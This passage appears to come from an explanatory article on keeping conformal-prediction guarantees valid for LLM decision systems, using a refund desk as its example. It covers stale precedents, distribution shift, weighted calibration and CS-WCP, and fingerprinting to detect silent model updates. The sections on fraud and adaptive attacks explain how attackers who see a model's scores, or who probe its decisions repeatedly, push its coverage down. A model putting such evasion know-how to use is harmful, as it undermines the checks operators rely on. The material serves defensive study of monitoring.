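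The main test used 65 borderline requests under paraphrases of nine public policies. Each request came with three past cases that were near-copies of it. When the recorded decisions on those cases changed from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request 41.7 percentage points more often. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, one hour over the limit for an automatic refund. The model approved the request in none of six tries when the past cases were marked "deny" and in all six when they were marked "approve".

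Deleting the outdated decisions from past cases but keeping the facts doesn't remove the cases' influence. With the decisions deleted, the model approved the request 26.2 percentage points less often when the facts of the past cases supported approval than when they supported denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that the request may look weaker beside stronger ones. The effect was about the same for requests that human reviewers would approve as for those they would deny, so it was not simply a correction of the model's errors.

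These effects may be smaller for a plain 14-day limit than for a judgement call. With near-copies of a different request, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points. On 24 cases simple arithmetic could settle, such as counting days against a 14-day limit, the model was right 93.8% of the time with correct past decisions and 81.2% with reversed ones. This difference could be due to chance.

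A shop that uses past cases should therefore correct them before it rescores its calibration claims, because they affect the scores. It might ask a model to redo the old decisions. When Yao and colleagues reversed the quarter of stored decisions most likely to be retrieved, the model's rulings moved 40 points towards the errors. Having a model decide the retrieved cases again cut this shift to between 5 and 10 points. Decisions made under an outdated rule would probably also cluster among the cases most similar to the new claim. But the experiment did not change the policy, and a model that overlooks a new limit would also make mistakes when relabelling. Any such mistakes in the calibration set count towards ε.

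### Vague rules and labellers who disagree

Staff can apply a 14-day return limit by checking a date, but they may disagree about a rule that allows returns with "reasonable" wear. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that enforce written rules, bans words such as "inappropriate", "excessive" and "reasonable" from its exceptions and conditions. It also requires criteria that two labellers would agree on, although language models, not people, check whether a rule meets this standard.

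If two labellers disagree on 10% of claims and one of them labels the calibration set, the guarantee for the other's decisions is only 80%, by the same bound as before. Lu and colleagues had pairs of moderators independently label a random tenth of the posts in each of five rounds, and repeated the work unless the moderators agreed on more than 95%. Even at that standard, disagreement could affect nearly as many claims as the new refund window does.

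Relabelling only the affected claims can make the problem worse. Suppose a stricter reviewer takes over when the rule changes, relabels the late claims and will judge all later disputes. The other labels still reflect the old reviewer's standard, so the calibration set no longer matches future decisions. The shop can avoid this by having the same people apply the same written criteria to old and new claims. If reasonable people still disagree, it can randomly assign a reviewer to each old and new claim. The guarantee then covers the decision of a randomly chosen reviewer, which is less than a customer might expect from the phrase "correct decision".

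### Customers who respond to the rule

Relabelling also assumes that customers will keep making the same claims. But a customer who used to return a coat on day 20 may now return it by day 12, or not at all, which leaves too many late claims in the relabelled calibration set. If the new policy still accepts faulty goods after 14 days, more customers may report a fault to qualify for that exemption, and wording that used to be strong evidence of a fault becomes weaker evidence. Relabelling last year's honest claims can't correct for this.

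Lu (2026) argues in *One Probability, Two Roles* that when a system's decisions shape the data it later receives, a claim about long-run frequency in that system must state what stays fixed from one repetition to the next. For the refund desk, the relabelled threshold guarantees 90% coverage if customers behave as they did before the change. If they do not, the shop needs evidence from claims that arrived under the new rule.

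### Why unlabelled claims are not enough

New claims are plentiful, but labelling them is expensive because someone must apply the new rule to each one. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, prove that no method can usefully recalibrate from old labelled claims and new unlabelled ones if there is no limit on how the correct decisions may have changed. With two possible answers, a method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α whatever the new correct answers are must return at least 2(1 − α) answers on average.

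The proof compares two worlds with the same old data and the same new claims. In the first, "approve" is now correct for every claim, and in the second, "deny" is. Without new labels, the method has the same inputs in both worlds, so it must behave the same way. The guarantee therefore requires both P(approve ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α, from the first world, and P(deny ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α, from the second. The average number of answers in the set is the sum of these two probabilities, so it is at least 2(1 − α).

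At α = 0.10, the prediction sets contain on average at least 1.8 of the 2 possible answers. The desk can then automate at most 20% of claims, no more than with the useless model in the first section. More unlabelled claims do not help, because they look the same in both worlds.

A real rule change is much less arbitrary, and the shop has both versions of the text. Shihab and Afrin include a penalty κ in their coverage guarantee for changes in the correct answers. When each claim has one correct decision, κ is the share of claims on which that decision changes, which is 6% in the refund example. They note that unlabelled claims cannot put an upper limit on κ without further assumptions, but the shop can get one by reading the two policies and counting the affected claims.

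With that limit, the shop could keep its old labels. It would rescore the old claims with the new prompt and set the threshold for 96% coverage of the old correct decisions, which guarantees at least 90% coverage of the new ones. But if the model follows the new rule, the old label "approve" scores about 0.97 on the six changed claims out of 99, and the threshold, now the 96th smallest score, is also about 0.97. Because those six claims were not relabelled, the desk would keep both decisions on nearly every claim and send almost all its work to people.

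## Changed traffic, new products and new kinds of fraud

A threshold can stop meeting its error budget even if the model, prompt and policy text stay the same, because customers determine which claims arrive. In the mildest case, only the proportions of familiar kinds of claim change.

### Familiar claims in new proportions

Suppose the refund desk has an error budget of 5%. Its threshold misses the correct decision on 2% of claims about ordinary purchases and on 15% of claims about gifts, which are harder because the person returning a gift often has no receipt. For most of the year, gifts make up 20% of claims, and the desk misses 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6% overall. After Christmas, gifts make up half of claims, and the desk misses 8.5%. Only the mix of claims has changed, as in the earlier example of electronics and clothing.

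The margin was small from the start, since the overall miss rate passes 5% once gifts exceed 23% of claims. But the overall rate can never exceed 15%, the rate for gifts alone, and a manager who knows the miss rate for each group can calculate the overall rate for any mix in advance.

### Weighting the old claims

Weighted conformal prediction is the full form of the density-ratio weighting described in the second section. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced it in 2019, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Suppose the shop has 1,000 calibration claims, of which 800 are ordinary and 200 concern gifts. The method has four steps:

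1. The shop divides each group's new share of claims by its old share. This density ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for ordinary claims and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for gifts.
2. It gives each calibration claim its group's ratio as a weight. The 800 ordinary claims then weigh 500 in total, and so do the 200 gift claims, which matches the even mix.
3. It gives each new claim a weight in the same way.
4. For each possible decision on the new claim, it adds up the weights of the calibration claims that score at least as high as that decision, adds the new claim's own weight, and divides by the total weight of all 1,001 claims. It keeps the decision if the result is above α.

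In the notation of Shihab and Afrin, the desk keeps decision y for claim x if

[w(x) + Σᵢ w(Xᵢ) · 1{Sᵢ ≥ S(x, y)}] / [w(x) + Σᵢ w(Xᵢ)] > α,

where w is the density ratio, S(x, y) is the decision's score, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The proof adapts the rank argument from the first section. If all 1,001 claims are shuffled into one pile, each was equally likely to be the new one under the old mix. Now each gift claim is four times as likely to be the new one as each ordinary claim, because their weights are 2.5 and 0.625. The desk drops the correct decision only if its score is among the highest scores that together carry at most α of the total weight, and the chance of that is at most α. The argument requires that the correct decision for a given claim has not changed, since otherwise the weights would also depend on the decision.

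In the example, suppose 17 ordinary claims and 32 gift claims in the calibration set score above the old threshold. They make up 4.9% of the claims but about 9% of the weight. For a new gift claim, the threshold has to rise until perhaps 4 ordinary claims and 18 gift claims score above it. Those claims have a total weight of 47.5, and adding the new claim's weight of 2.5 gives 50 out of 1,002.5, just under 5%.

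Unequal weights also make the threshold less stable. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

The threshold varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with only 640 equally weighted claims. If gifts rose to 90% of claims, this effective sample size would fall to 246.

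### A separate threshold for each group

Weighting restores the average miss rate, but the rates for the two groups still differ. At the raised threshold, the desk misses 4 of the 800 ordinary calibration claims and 18 of the 200 gift claims. The shop could instead use group thresholds, as in the first section, one for ordinary claims and another for gift claims.

| Method | Ordinary claims missed | Gift claims missed | Missed overall in an even mix |
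|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 2% | 15% | 8.5% |
| Weighted threshold | 0.5% | 9% | 4.75% |
| Separate thresholds | About 5% | About 5% | About 5% |

If the desk misses at most 5% in each group, it misses at most 5% in any mixture of them, so the shop does not need to know the new proportions. Separate thresholds are therefore safer when there are few groups and the mix changes often.

Setting a separate threshold for each group leaves less data for each one. The gift threshold depends on only 200 claims, so the coverage it achieves has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for ordinary claims. With a 5% budget, a group with fewer than 19 calibration claims gets an infinite threshold, and all its claims go to people. The shop must also be able to tell which group a claim belongs to before deciding it. Weighting is more flexible because a density ratio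 can vary smoothly with price, date or wording, but the shop must estimate a more complicated ratio.

### Proportions the shop has to estimate

The shop usually has to estimate what share of its new claims are gifts. If it finds 60 gifts in a random sample of 120 new claims, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true share is about 41% to 59%. Using only 50% in the formula ignores that uncertainty.

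Shihab and Afrin carry it into the prediction sets with a method called confidence-set weighted conformal prediction (CS-WCP). The operator counts the groups in an unlabelled sample of old cases and another of new cases, then computes an interval for each group's share of old and of new cases. The intervals are wide enough that, with a chosen probability, they all contain the true shares. Suppose the gift share was between 13% and 28% before and is between 41% and 59% now. The density ratio for gifts is then between 41/28 (about 1.5) and 59/13 (about 4.5). For ordinary claims it is between 0.47 and 0.82. The desk keeps a decision in the prediction set if at least one combination of ratios in these ranges would keep it.

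The desk does not have to try every combination of ratios, because multiplying the weighted rule by its denominator turns it into a sum with one term for each group. The desk uses the highest ratio for each group where that makes the sum larger and the lowest ratio for the others, then checks whether the sum is positive.

Coverage is at least 1 − α − δ − τ − κ, where δ is the chance that some interval is wrong and κ is the previous section's penalty for changes in the correct answers. The new term, τ, measures how far the mix has changed inside the groups. If gift claims used to be mostly about scarves and are now mostly about phones, the operator can count gift claims correctly and still miss the change. The operator chooses δ but cannot use unlabelled cases to put an upper limit on τ or κ.

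Shihab and Afrin tested the method on eight small open models that judged whether another model's output was correct, so each set could hold up to two answers. In 336 constructed shifts, they mixed three known sources at 60%, 20% and 20%, then changed which source made up the 60%. In 336 natural shifts, they calibrated on one task, such as grade-school mathematics, and tested on another, such as reading comprehension, using three groups that a clustering algorithm had found in the text. The target was 90% coverage, and "Below target" in the table is how many of the 336 tests of each kind had measured coverage under 90%.

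| Method and error budget | Constructed: coverage | Below target | Set size | Natural: coverage | Below target | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10% | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| Ordinary, 7.5% | 97.1% | 16 | 1.74 | 89.8% | 110 | 1.65 |
| Ordinary, 2% | 99.1% | 1 | 1.86 | 97.1% | 31 | 1.88 |
| Estimated group weights, 10% | 96.4% | 28 | 1.70 | 95.1% | 59 | 1.84 |
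| Estimated group weights, 7.5% | 97.5% | 8 | 1.76 | 97.0% | 38 | 1.89 |
| CS-WCP, 10% | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

At the same error budget, CS-WCP had the fewest tests below target in both experiments. Some shortfalls were unavoidable because most of the constructed tests used only 150 calibration and 150 test cases. Even weighting by the true ratios, which the researchers knew for the constructed shifts, left 27 tests below 90%.

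An ordinary threshold with a stricter budget is simpler and does about as well as CS-WCP. On the constructed shifts, a 7.5% budget gave sets of the same average size, with 16 shortfalls instead of 13. On the natural shifts, a 2% budget did better than CS-WCP, with 31 shortfalls instead of 48 and almost the same set size. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that a more conservative threshold can reproduce most of the gain on the constructed shifts. They argue that CS-WCP has an advantage because its extra caution follows from the counts, whereas someone chose the stricter budgets after seeing which ones worked. That helps an operator without labels from the new mix, who couldn't know whether to choose 7.5% or 2%.

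CS-WCP's sets are large enough to limit its use. A rule that ignores the cases, keeping both answers 90% of the time and neither otherwise, reaches 90% coverage with an average of 1.8 answers per set, the minimum from the previous section. On the natural shifts, CS-WCP averaged 1.87 answers per set, but its coverage was above 90%. That rule would need 1.92 answers per set to match this coverage, so CS-WCP's sets were smaller by about 0.05 answers. On the constructed shifts, they were smaller by about 0.2.

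A manager can also use these figures to estimate how often the automated answers are wrong. If no set was empty on the natural shifts, 13% of cases got a single answer, and these included all the misses, which made up 3.8% of cases. About 29% of the single answers were therefore wrong. On the constructed shifts, 25.6% of cases got a single answer, and about a tenth of those were wrong.

### When the new mix is harder

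The gift example assumed that the shop could tell the difficult group apart. Often the incoming cases simply become harder. Salem and colleagues tested this with the science questions and three models from their prompt experiment. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard, calibrated one threshold on an equal mix of the three, and applied it to a mix of 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard. The limit on errors among answered questions was again 10%. The table gives the share of 500 random trials in which the error rate exceeded that limit.

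| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, same mix | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| One threshold, harder mix | 47% | 32% | 15% |
| Threshold for each difficulty group, harder mix | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| One threshold, harder mix by another model's scores | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Threshold for each group, harder mix by another model's scores | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The paper defines a violation as a trial in which the error rate over all answered questions exceeds 10%. The 47% and the 11% therefore measure the same thing, and the change of mix accounts for the difference between them, although the paper's introduction describes the 47% as violations of a budget for each group. With a single threshold, the error rate in the worst difficulty group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix.

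The 11% is more than twice the 5% that the method allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. Two features of the test are more likely causes. The researchers tested 100 thresholds and chose the largest that passed the bound, which made it more likely that a bad one would pass by chance. They also split one fixed pool of questions in half, so when the calibration half happened to be easy, the test half was correspondingly hard.

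In the first three rows, a "hard" question is one on which the model's own confidence is low. Adding more hard questions therefore automatically adds more questions near or beyond the threshold, which might have produced the effect artificially. The last two rows avoid this problem by using a different model's scores to define difficulty. The failures became less common for Qwen and more common for the other two models, so the definition of difficulty did not create them.

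Group thresholds perform very well in the table, but they also make the system answer less often. Salem and colleagues therefore tightened a single threshold until the system answered exactly as many questions as it did under their group-based method. For Qwen and Llama, the worst group then exceeded 10% in only 1.0% and 1.4% of trials under the harder mix, the same as with the group-based method. Most of the protection came from answering only about a third of the questions. Group thresholds are still useful in practice because they find a safe answer rate automatically, whereas the single threshold in this comparison was set to match that rate.

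A similar problem affects systems that check text for false statements. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests filters that split a language model's answer into separate statements, score how well a reference text supports each one, and delete those with low scores. A threshold calibrated for 90% should leave only true statements in at least 90% of answers. The researchers calibrated once on material from the model under test and once on 50 human-labelled examples of GPT-4 output from an earlier study.

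When the GPT-4 examples were used for calibration, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, particularly when the target was strict. The drop was largest on mathematics problems. Some scorers met the target but also deleted many true statements, and the same scorers behaved differently with a different model. People had labelled the GPT-4 examples, while GPT-5 nano labelled the other calibration set, so part of the drop may come from different standards of truth rather than from the change of source.

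### Products with no history

Suppose the shop starts selling mattresses. None of its calibration claims concern a mattress, so the density ratio for mattress claims is their new share divided by zero, which is infinite. The weighted rule keeps both decisions for every mattress claim, because the new claim's own weight exceeds that of all the calibration claims combined. This is right, because the old claims contain no evidence about how the model scores mattress claims.

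A very rare group has nearly the same effect. If 2 of the 1,000 calibration claims concern mattresses and a fifth of new claims do, each mattress claim has a weight of 100. A new mattress claim then carries 9% of the total weight by itself. This exceeds the 5% budget, so the desk keeps both decisions whatever their scores.

Programmers often add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero, as Shihab and Afrin do in their simpler weighting method, but this can hide the problem. If a sample of 120 old claims contains no mattresses and a sample of 120 new ones contains 12, the ratio becomes 12.5/0.5 = 25 instead of infinity. With 1,000 calibration claims, a weight of 25 is less than 3% of the total, so the desk starts deciding mattress claims automatically, using a threshold that comes entirely from other products. CS-WCP avoids this error because its lower limit for the old share is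 zero, which makes the upper limit for the ratio infinite and keeps both decisions in the set.

A shop knows when it adds a product and can send claims about it to people until it has labelled enough of them. If it forgets, overall coverage can fall by no more than the new product's share of claims allows. If mattresses make up 10% of claims and coverage on the rest is still 95%, overall coverage is at least 85.5%, even if the desk gets every mattress claim wrong. A new kind of claim about an old product, such as a battery fault that appears after a software update, is harder to notice because the product name is familiar.

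When cases have many features, old and new cases may hardly overlap even though no single feature has new values. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested weighting in this situation. Li fine-tuned language models to read summaries of network connections and assign each connection one of five traffic labels. The calibration connections were unaltered, but the test connections had random changes to features that an attacker controls, such as the number of packets sent. To estimate the density ratio, Li trained a classifier to tell altered connections from unaltered ones. If the classifier gives a connection probability h of being altered, the estimated ratio is h/(1 − h).

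The target coverage was 95%. The table gives averages over three runs with the Llama 3 8B model, using the smaller of two limits on the changes.

| Dataset | Old threshold | Weighted threshold | Threshold from altered calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Weighting recovered about half of the loss on the first dataset and none on the second. On the third, coverage varied widely around the average. With the larger limit on changes, it was 16%, 73% and 64% in the three runs. Li suggests that the classifier could separate old from new connections almost perfectly, so nearly all the weight went to a few calibration cases and the effective sample size became very small. An operator can check for this without labels by computing the effective sample size before using a weighted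 threshold.

Salem and colleagues found that weighting had a modest effect in a test where the old threshold was too strict. With a threshold calibrated on a harder academic benchmark, Llama answered 28.8% of the science questions. Weighting raised this to about 38%, while calibrating on the science questions themselves raised it to 69.5%.

### More fraud, then better fraud

If a familiar kind of false claim becomes ten times as common, the desk may exceed its error budget because it gets a larger share of those claims wrong than of honest ones. The shop can guard against this with a separate threshold for each decision, computed only from calibration claims that deserved that decision. At least 95% of claims that deserve denial then have "deny" in their sets, whether such claims are 2% or 20% of the total. The desk automatically approves a claim only if "approve" is alone in its set, so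 it automatically approves at most 5% of the claims that deserve denial.

Li tested separate thresholds for each label on the altered network traffic. With one threshold for all labels, overall coverage was close to 95%, but coverage of the worst label was 48% on HIKARI-2021 and 60% on CIC-IDS-2018. Separate thresholds raised the worst label's coverage to 98% and 94%. The prediction sets grew noticeably on HIKARI-2021 but hardly at all on CIC-IDS-2018, where they already contained most of the labels.

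The protection lasts only while false claims look the way they used to. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured what happens when false claims become harder to recognise. Their system checks citations in AI-written literature reviews. A small model estimates the probability that a cited passage supports a sentence, and the system flags the citation for review if the estimate is at or below a threshold. Goo and colleagues calibrated the threshold only on unsupported citations, so that the system would catch at least 90% of them however common they were.

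The system caught 90% of unsupported citations, as intended, on held-out cases like those in the calibration set. These cases were easy because the researchers had made them by pairing a sentence with another passage from the same paper. The model gave them an average probability of support of only 0.20. In a second dataset, people had labelled passages that were on the right topic but did not support the claim. The model gave these an average probability of 0.50, and the same threshold caught 37% of them. A stricter threshold, set to catch 98% of the easy cases, caught 61% of the hard ones.

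A refund desk faces the same risk if it calibrates on false claims it has already caught, since those are probably the clumsy ones. Goo and colleagues report that recalibrating on unsupported citations like those in actual use restores the guarantee but leaves people more flags to review. In their main test, the system flagged about 3% to 6% of the citations from two literature-review systems. That test used easy calibration cases, and the percentage would be higher with realistic ones.

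Fraudsters may also copy the wording of honest claims. Suppose that 1,000 claims a month describe a parcel that arrived damaged, and 20 of them are false. If fraudsters add 200 copied claims, the share of false claims with this wording rises from 2% to 18%. Giving damaged-parcel claims more weight in the calibration set doesn't correct the threshold for the new claims, because 98% of the old claims that gain weight were honest.

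### Fraudsters who learn from the desk's decisions

A fraudster who studies the desk's decisions breaks exchangeability more directly. The calibration claims predate the threshold, but the fraudster writes the next claim after seeing which earlier ones the desk approved. The new claim therefore depends on the threshold, and through it on the calibration set, so swapping it with one of the old claims would change the joint distribution.

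Suppose the desk wrongly approves 5% of false claims written by people who know nothing about the system. If one person tries 20 different stories, each with an independent 5% chance of approval, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The person can then reuse the successful story and share it with others. The desk may miss every one of those later claims, even though the model and the threshold have not changed.

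Real attempts are less independent than that. Li tested the effect with an attacker who tried 20 random changes to a network connection and kept the most damaging one. The threshold came from calibration data with one random change to each connection. When the attacker chose the change using a different model from the one under attack, coverage stayed close to the 95% target, even though the chosen changes turned 66% to 72% of correct predictions on CIC-IDS-2018 into wrong ones. When the attacker could see the scores of the model under attack, coverage fell to about 87% for Llama 3 8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B.

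Access to the system's own scores therefore made more difference than the number of attempts, which is a reason for a shop not to tell customers how confident its system was. A refund fraudster who sees only the decision learns less from each attempt than the attacker in the experiment, who also knew the true label. But the experiment stopped at 20 attempts and the attacker did not know the threshold, so a more persistent or better-informed attacker might do more damage.

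### Calibrating on simulated attacks

If the shop can predict how fraudsters will alter their claims, it can alter its calibration claims in the same way and compute the threshold from those. Li proves that this restores the usual guarantee if the changes to the calibration cases and the changes to new cases are independent random draws from the same distribution. Every altered case, old or new, then comes from a single distribution, so the altered cases are exchangeable. The method works on all three datasets in the network table, where the last column shows coverage close to 95%.

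An attacker who selects the most damaging of 20 changes does not satisfy the condition, which is why coverage fell in the adaptive tests. The general bound from the second section still applies, so the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the simulated and the real scores. But nobody can compute that distance before an attack. Li points out that a measured loss gives only a lower limit on it. A fall of 19 percentage points shows that the distance is at least 0.19, but not how much a stronger attack could reduce coverage.

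Even a correct simulation may leave the desk with little to automate. On HIKARI-2021, the model still ranked the true label first for 92% of the altered connections, and prediction sets contained about one label. On CIC-IDS-2018, it ranked the true label first only 32% of the time, so the sets had to include an average of 4.2 of the five labels to reach 95% coverage. Honest customers' claims also get larger sets, because the desk cannot tell which claims a fraudster has altered and must apply the looser threshold to all of them.

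The simulation also has to include the right amount of fraud. Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the true statements in their test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully true answers fell well below target. When they added false statements to a tenth of the calibration material, the share was still far below target. Raising that to a quarter, to match the test answers, brought the share back to target, but the filter then removed every statement from many more answers. Part of the recovery came from these empty answers, which the researchers count as true. An operator who doesn't know how much fraud to expect could update the threshold as labelled outcomes arrive, which a later section covers.

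### Scoring only what a fraudster cannot alter

If the model scores each case using only information that the attacker cannot alter, coverage stays the same under attack, and there is no need to predict what the attacker will do. An altered case gets the same score as the original, and therefore the same prediction set. Li notes that this holds even if the attacker knows the threshold, the calibration set and the correct label.

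It is hard to find features that an attacker cannot affect. In network data, an attacker who changes the number of packets also changes the packet rate, which the monitoring software calculates from it. Li therefore changed the controllable features at random many times, then removed them and every other feature that changed with them. On RT-IoT2022, this left five of the full model's twenty features. None of the 180 rounds of attack across three models changed the model's input. When Li removed only the directly controllable features, the attacks still reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

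For models using all twenty features, the same attacks cut coverage from about 95% to less than 1%. But these models were more than 99% accurate on unaltered traffic, compared with 86% to 92% for models limited to the five safe features. These results come from one dataset, and random trials can miss a dependence between features that a determined attacker might find.

At the refund desk, the safe information might include the carrier's delivery record, the weight of the returned parcel and the date of the order. The desk would have to ignore the customer's description and photographs, although they are often the best evidence an honest customer has. The guarantee applies when someone alters a claim that would have arrived anyway, but a fraudster can also choose which claims to file. Someone who learns that the desk approves returns of cheap items with a clean delivery record can buy such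 items and make false claims about them. The carrier's records would still be accurate, but the correct decision for those inputs would change from "approve" to "deny".

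## Detecting changed components with fingerprints

An operator can check whether its own system has changed since calibration, even though it cannot stop customers and fraudsters from changing what they send. It stores a short identifier of the system, called a fingerprint, with the threshold and later compares it with the running system's fingerprint. A configuration fingerprint summarises the system's recorded parts. A behavioural fingerprint records how a model answers fixed questions, so it can reveal changes missing from the operator's records.

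### Hashing the configuration

The refund desk can build and use a configuration fingerprint in five steps:

1. The operator lists every component that can affect a score. These are the model's name and version, the prompt with any solved examples, decoding settings such as temperature, the policy text, the index of past cases the model can retrieve, and the code that prepares each claim, for instance by shortening long emails. A desk with a separate judge lists both models.
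2. The operator writes the list in a fixed form, always with the same order, character encoding and number format. Otherwise, temperatures of 0.5 and 0.50 would look different. A large item such as the index can appear as its own hash.
3. A hash function turns the list into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits for an input of any length. The same input always gives the same output, and different inputs practically never do.
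4. The operator stores the hash with the threshold.
5. Before each decision, the desk rebuilds the list from the running system, hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. If they differ, the desk stops relying on the threshold and sends the claim to a person.

In step 5, the list has to come from the running system, because a program that hashes a configuration file will miss a setting that an engineer has overridden on the server.

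The operator also has to decide how to treat components that change routinely. If the shop adds the day's decided claims to its index every night, a hash check on the index will fail every morning. Leaving the index out of the fingerprint stops these alarms, but the fingerprint then won't detect a faulty import that fills the index with outdated decisions.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) uses hashes in a design for credit pipelines where AI agents screen applicants and draft decisions. Each version of the agents' instructions and tool logic has its own SHA-256 hash, and a log records the hashes before and after each proposed change. The log entries form a chain, so removing or reordering one makes verification fail. A supervisor can then check when each change occurred and which test it passed.

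The threshold is a poor fingerprint. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves that two independent calibrations of the same model agree on the threshold with probability zero when scores are continuous. An auditor who repeats the shop's calibration on new claims will therefore get a different threshold even if the system has not changed.

### False alarms and missed changes

Correcting a comma in the prompt changes the hash as completely as reversing the refund rule does, but it may not change any decisions. Even so, the operator cannot safely dismiss the alarm just by looking at the edit. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that minor choices of wording or model shifted the results of text-labelling tasks by 12 to 85 percentage points. To find out whether the edit affects the threshold, the operator can rescore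 the calibration claims with the corrected prompt. If all the correct decisions keep their scores, recalibration would give the same threshold.

Missing a change is the more dangerous error. If a provider updates a hosted model without changing its name, the list and its hash stay the same. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes using such a name without a fixed version as a software defect. A fixed version helps, but the provider's infrastructure can still alter the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

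Some providers return their own identifier. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, responses include a system_fingerprint field to help customers track changes to model configurations. A shop could add this field to its list, but the field can both miss changes and raise false alarms. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* acknowledges a small chance that responses will differ even when the field and all request settings match. Conversely, the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique* reports that a customer who logged four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo got one value three times and another once. Four requests to an old model are weak evidence about current services, but a provider that runs several configurations side by side would trigger constant alarms.

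A configuration fingerprint also cannot detect changed traffic, because claims are not on the list.

### Building a fingerprint from answers

To detect a silent update, an operator can ask the model the same questions again and compare the answers with its earlier ones. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, presents such a test for people who buy access to a model through a reseller and suspect that a cheaper model is answering. The test can also compare a model's current answers with its past ones.

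KBF first chooses questions, or probes, at the edge of the model's knowledge. The model generates obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. One probe for GPT-5.4 is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, with a stored answer of 126 °C. KBF then repeats each question with different wording or settings, and keeps it only if the answers agree within a tolerance, such as three degrees for boiling points. It can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The stored answer does not have to be true, because an error that one model repeats reliably can distinguish that model from others.

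Fang and colleagues tested this choice on four models. On boundary questions, each model repeated its stored answer 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave that answer 44% to 79% of the time. Common facts separated the models less well, because the other models gave the stored answer 78% to 96% of the time. On very obscure facts, each model repeated its own stored answer only 39% to 45% of the time.

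The second stage estimates ordinary noise. KBF repeats the chosen questions once, counts the answers that differ from the stored ones, and computes a 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the rate of disagreement. For GPT-5.4, five of 317 answers differed (1.6%), which gives a bound of about 4.1%.

In the third stage, KBF sends the questions to the service under test and counts the disagreements. It then calculates the probability of at least that many disagreements if the true rate were equal to the upper bound, and reports a difference if this probability is below 5%. For GPT-5.4, this takes about 20 disagreements, or 6.3% of the questions. Using the upper bound makes false alarms rarer, but the test will usually miss a rise in disagreement from 1.6% to 4%.

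In tests on 16 commercial services, KBF detected all 155 substitutions of a model from the same or a cheaper price tier. It raised no alarms in 16 retests of unchanged services or in 28 later ones. If those 44 retests were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.6%.

The 155 substitutions leave out replacements by a model from a more expensive tier, since a reseller has no reason to make them. But a provider's silent update may well be an improvement, so upgrades matter more to the refund desk. KBF detected 72 of the 85 upgrades. All 13 misses involved models with 115 probes or fewer, and ten involved GPT-4.1 nano. Fang and colleagues explain that a stronger model can reproduce many of a weaker model's correct answers.

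The researchers also compared each service's answers with its earlier ones. All 16 services were stable after seven weeks. By the ninth week, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's disagreement rate had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the researchers reproduced the shift on the model's official service. After 179 days, ten of the eleven services they retested still matched, but GLM-5's rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, far more than chance would explain.

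### From disagreements to an alarm

Suppose a model ordinarily disagrees with its stored answers on 2% of probes, and the shop asks 100 independent ones. It should expect about two disagreements. The probability of eight or more is

P(X ≥ 8) = Σⱼ₌₈¹⁰⁰ C(100, j) · 0.02ʲ · 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ ≈ 0.0009,

or about one in a thousand, so eight disagreements are strong evidence of a change. Fewer than eight are weak evidence that nothing changed. If an update raises the disagreement rate to 10%, the shop will see eight or more only 79% of the time. If it raises the rate to 5%, that figure is 13%.

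The calculation depends on the probes being independent. KBF sends them in batches of ten, so anything that affects one request can change several answers together. In an extreme case, the answers in a batch either all disagree or all agree, and each of ten batches has a 2% chance of disagreeing. The average disagreement rate is still 2%, but the chance of eight or more disagreements is now 18%, the chance that at least one batch disagrees. Fang and colleagues call independence a modelling assumption and use retests of unchanged services as a practical check. To detect resellers that substitute only some requests, they treat each batch as a single observation, which allows any form of dependence between probes within a batch.

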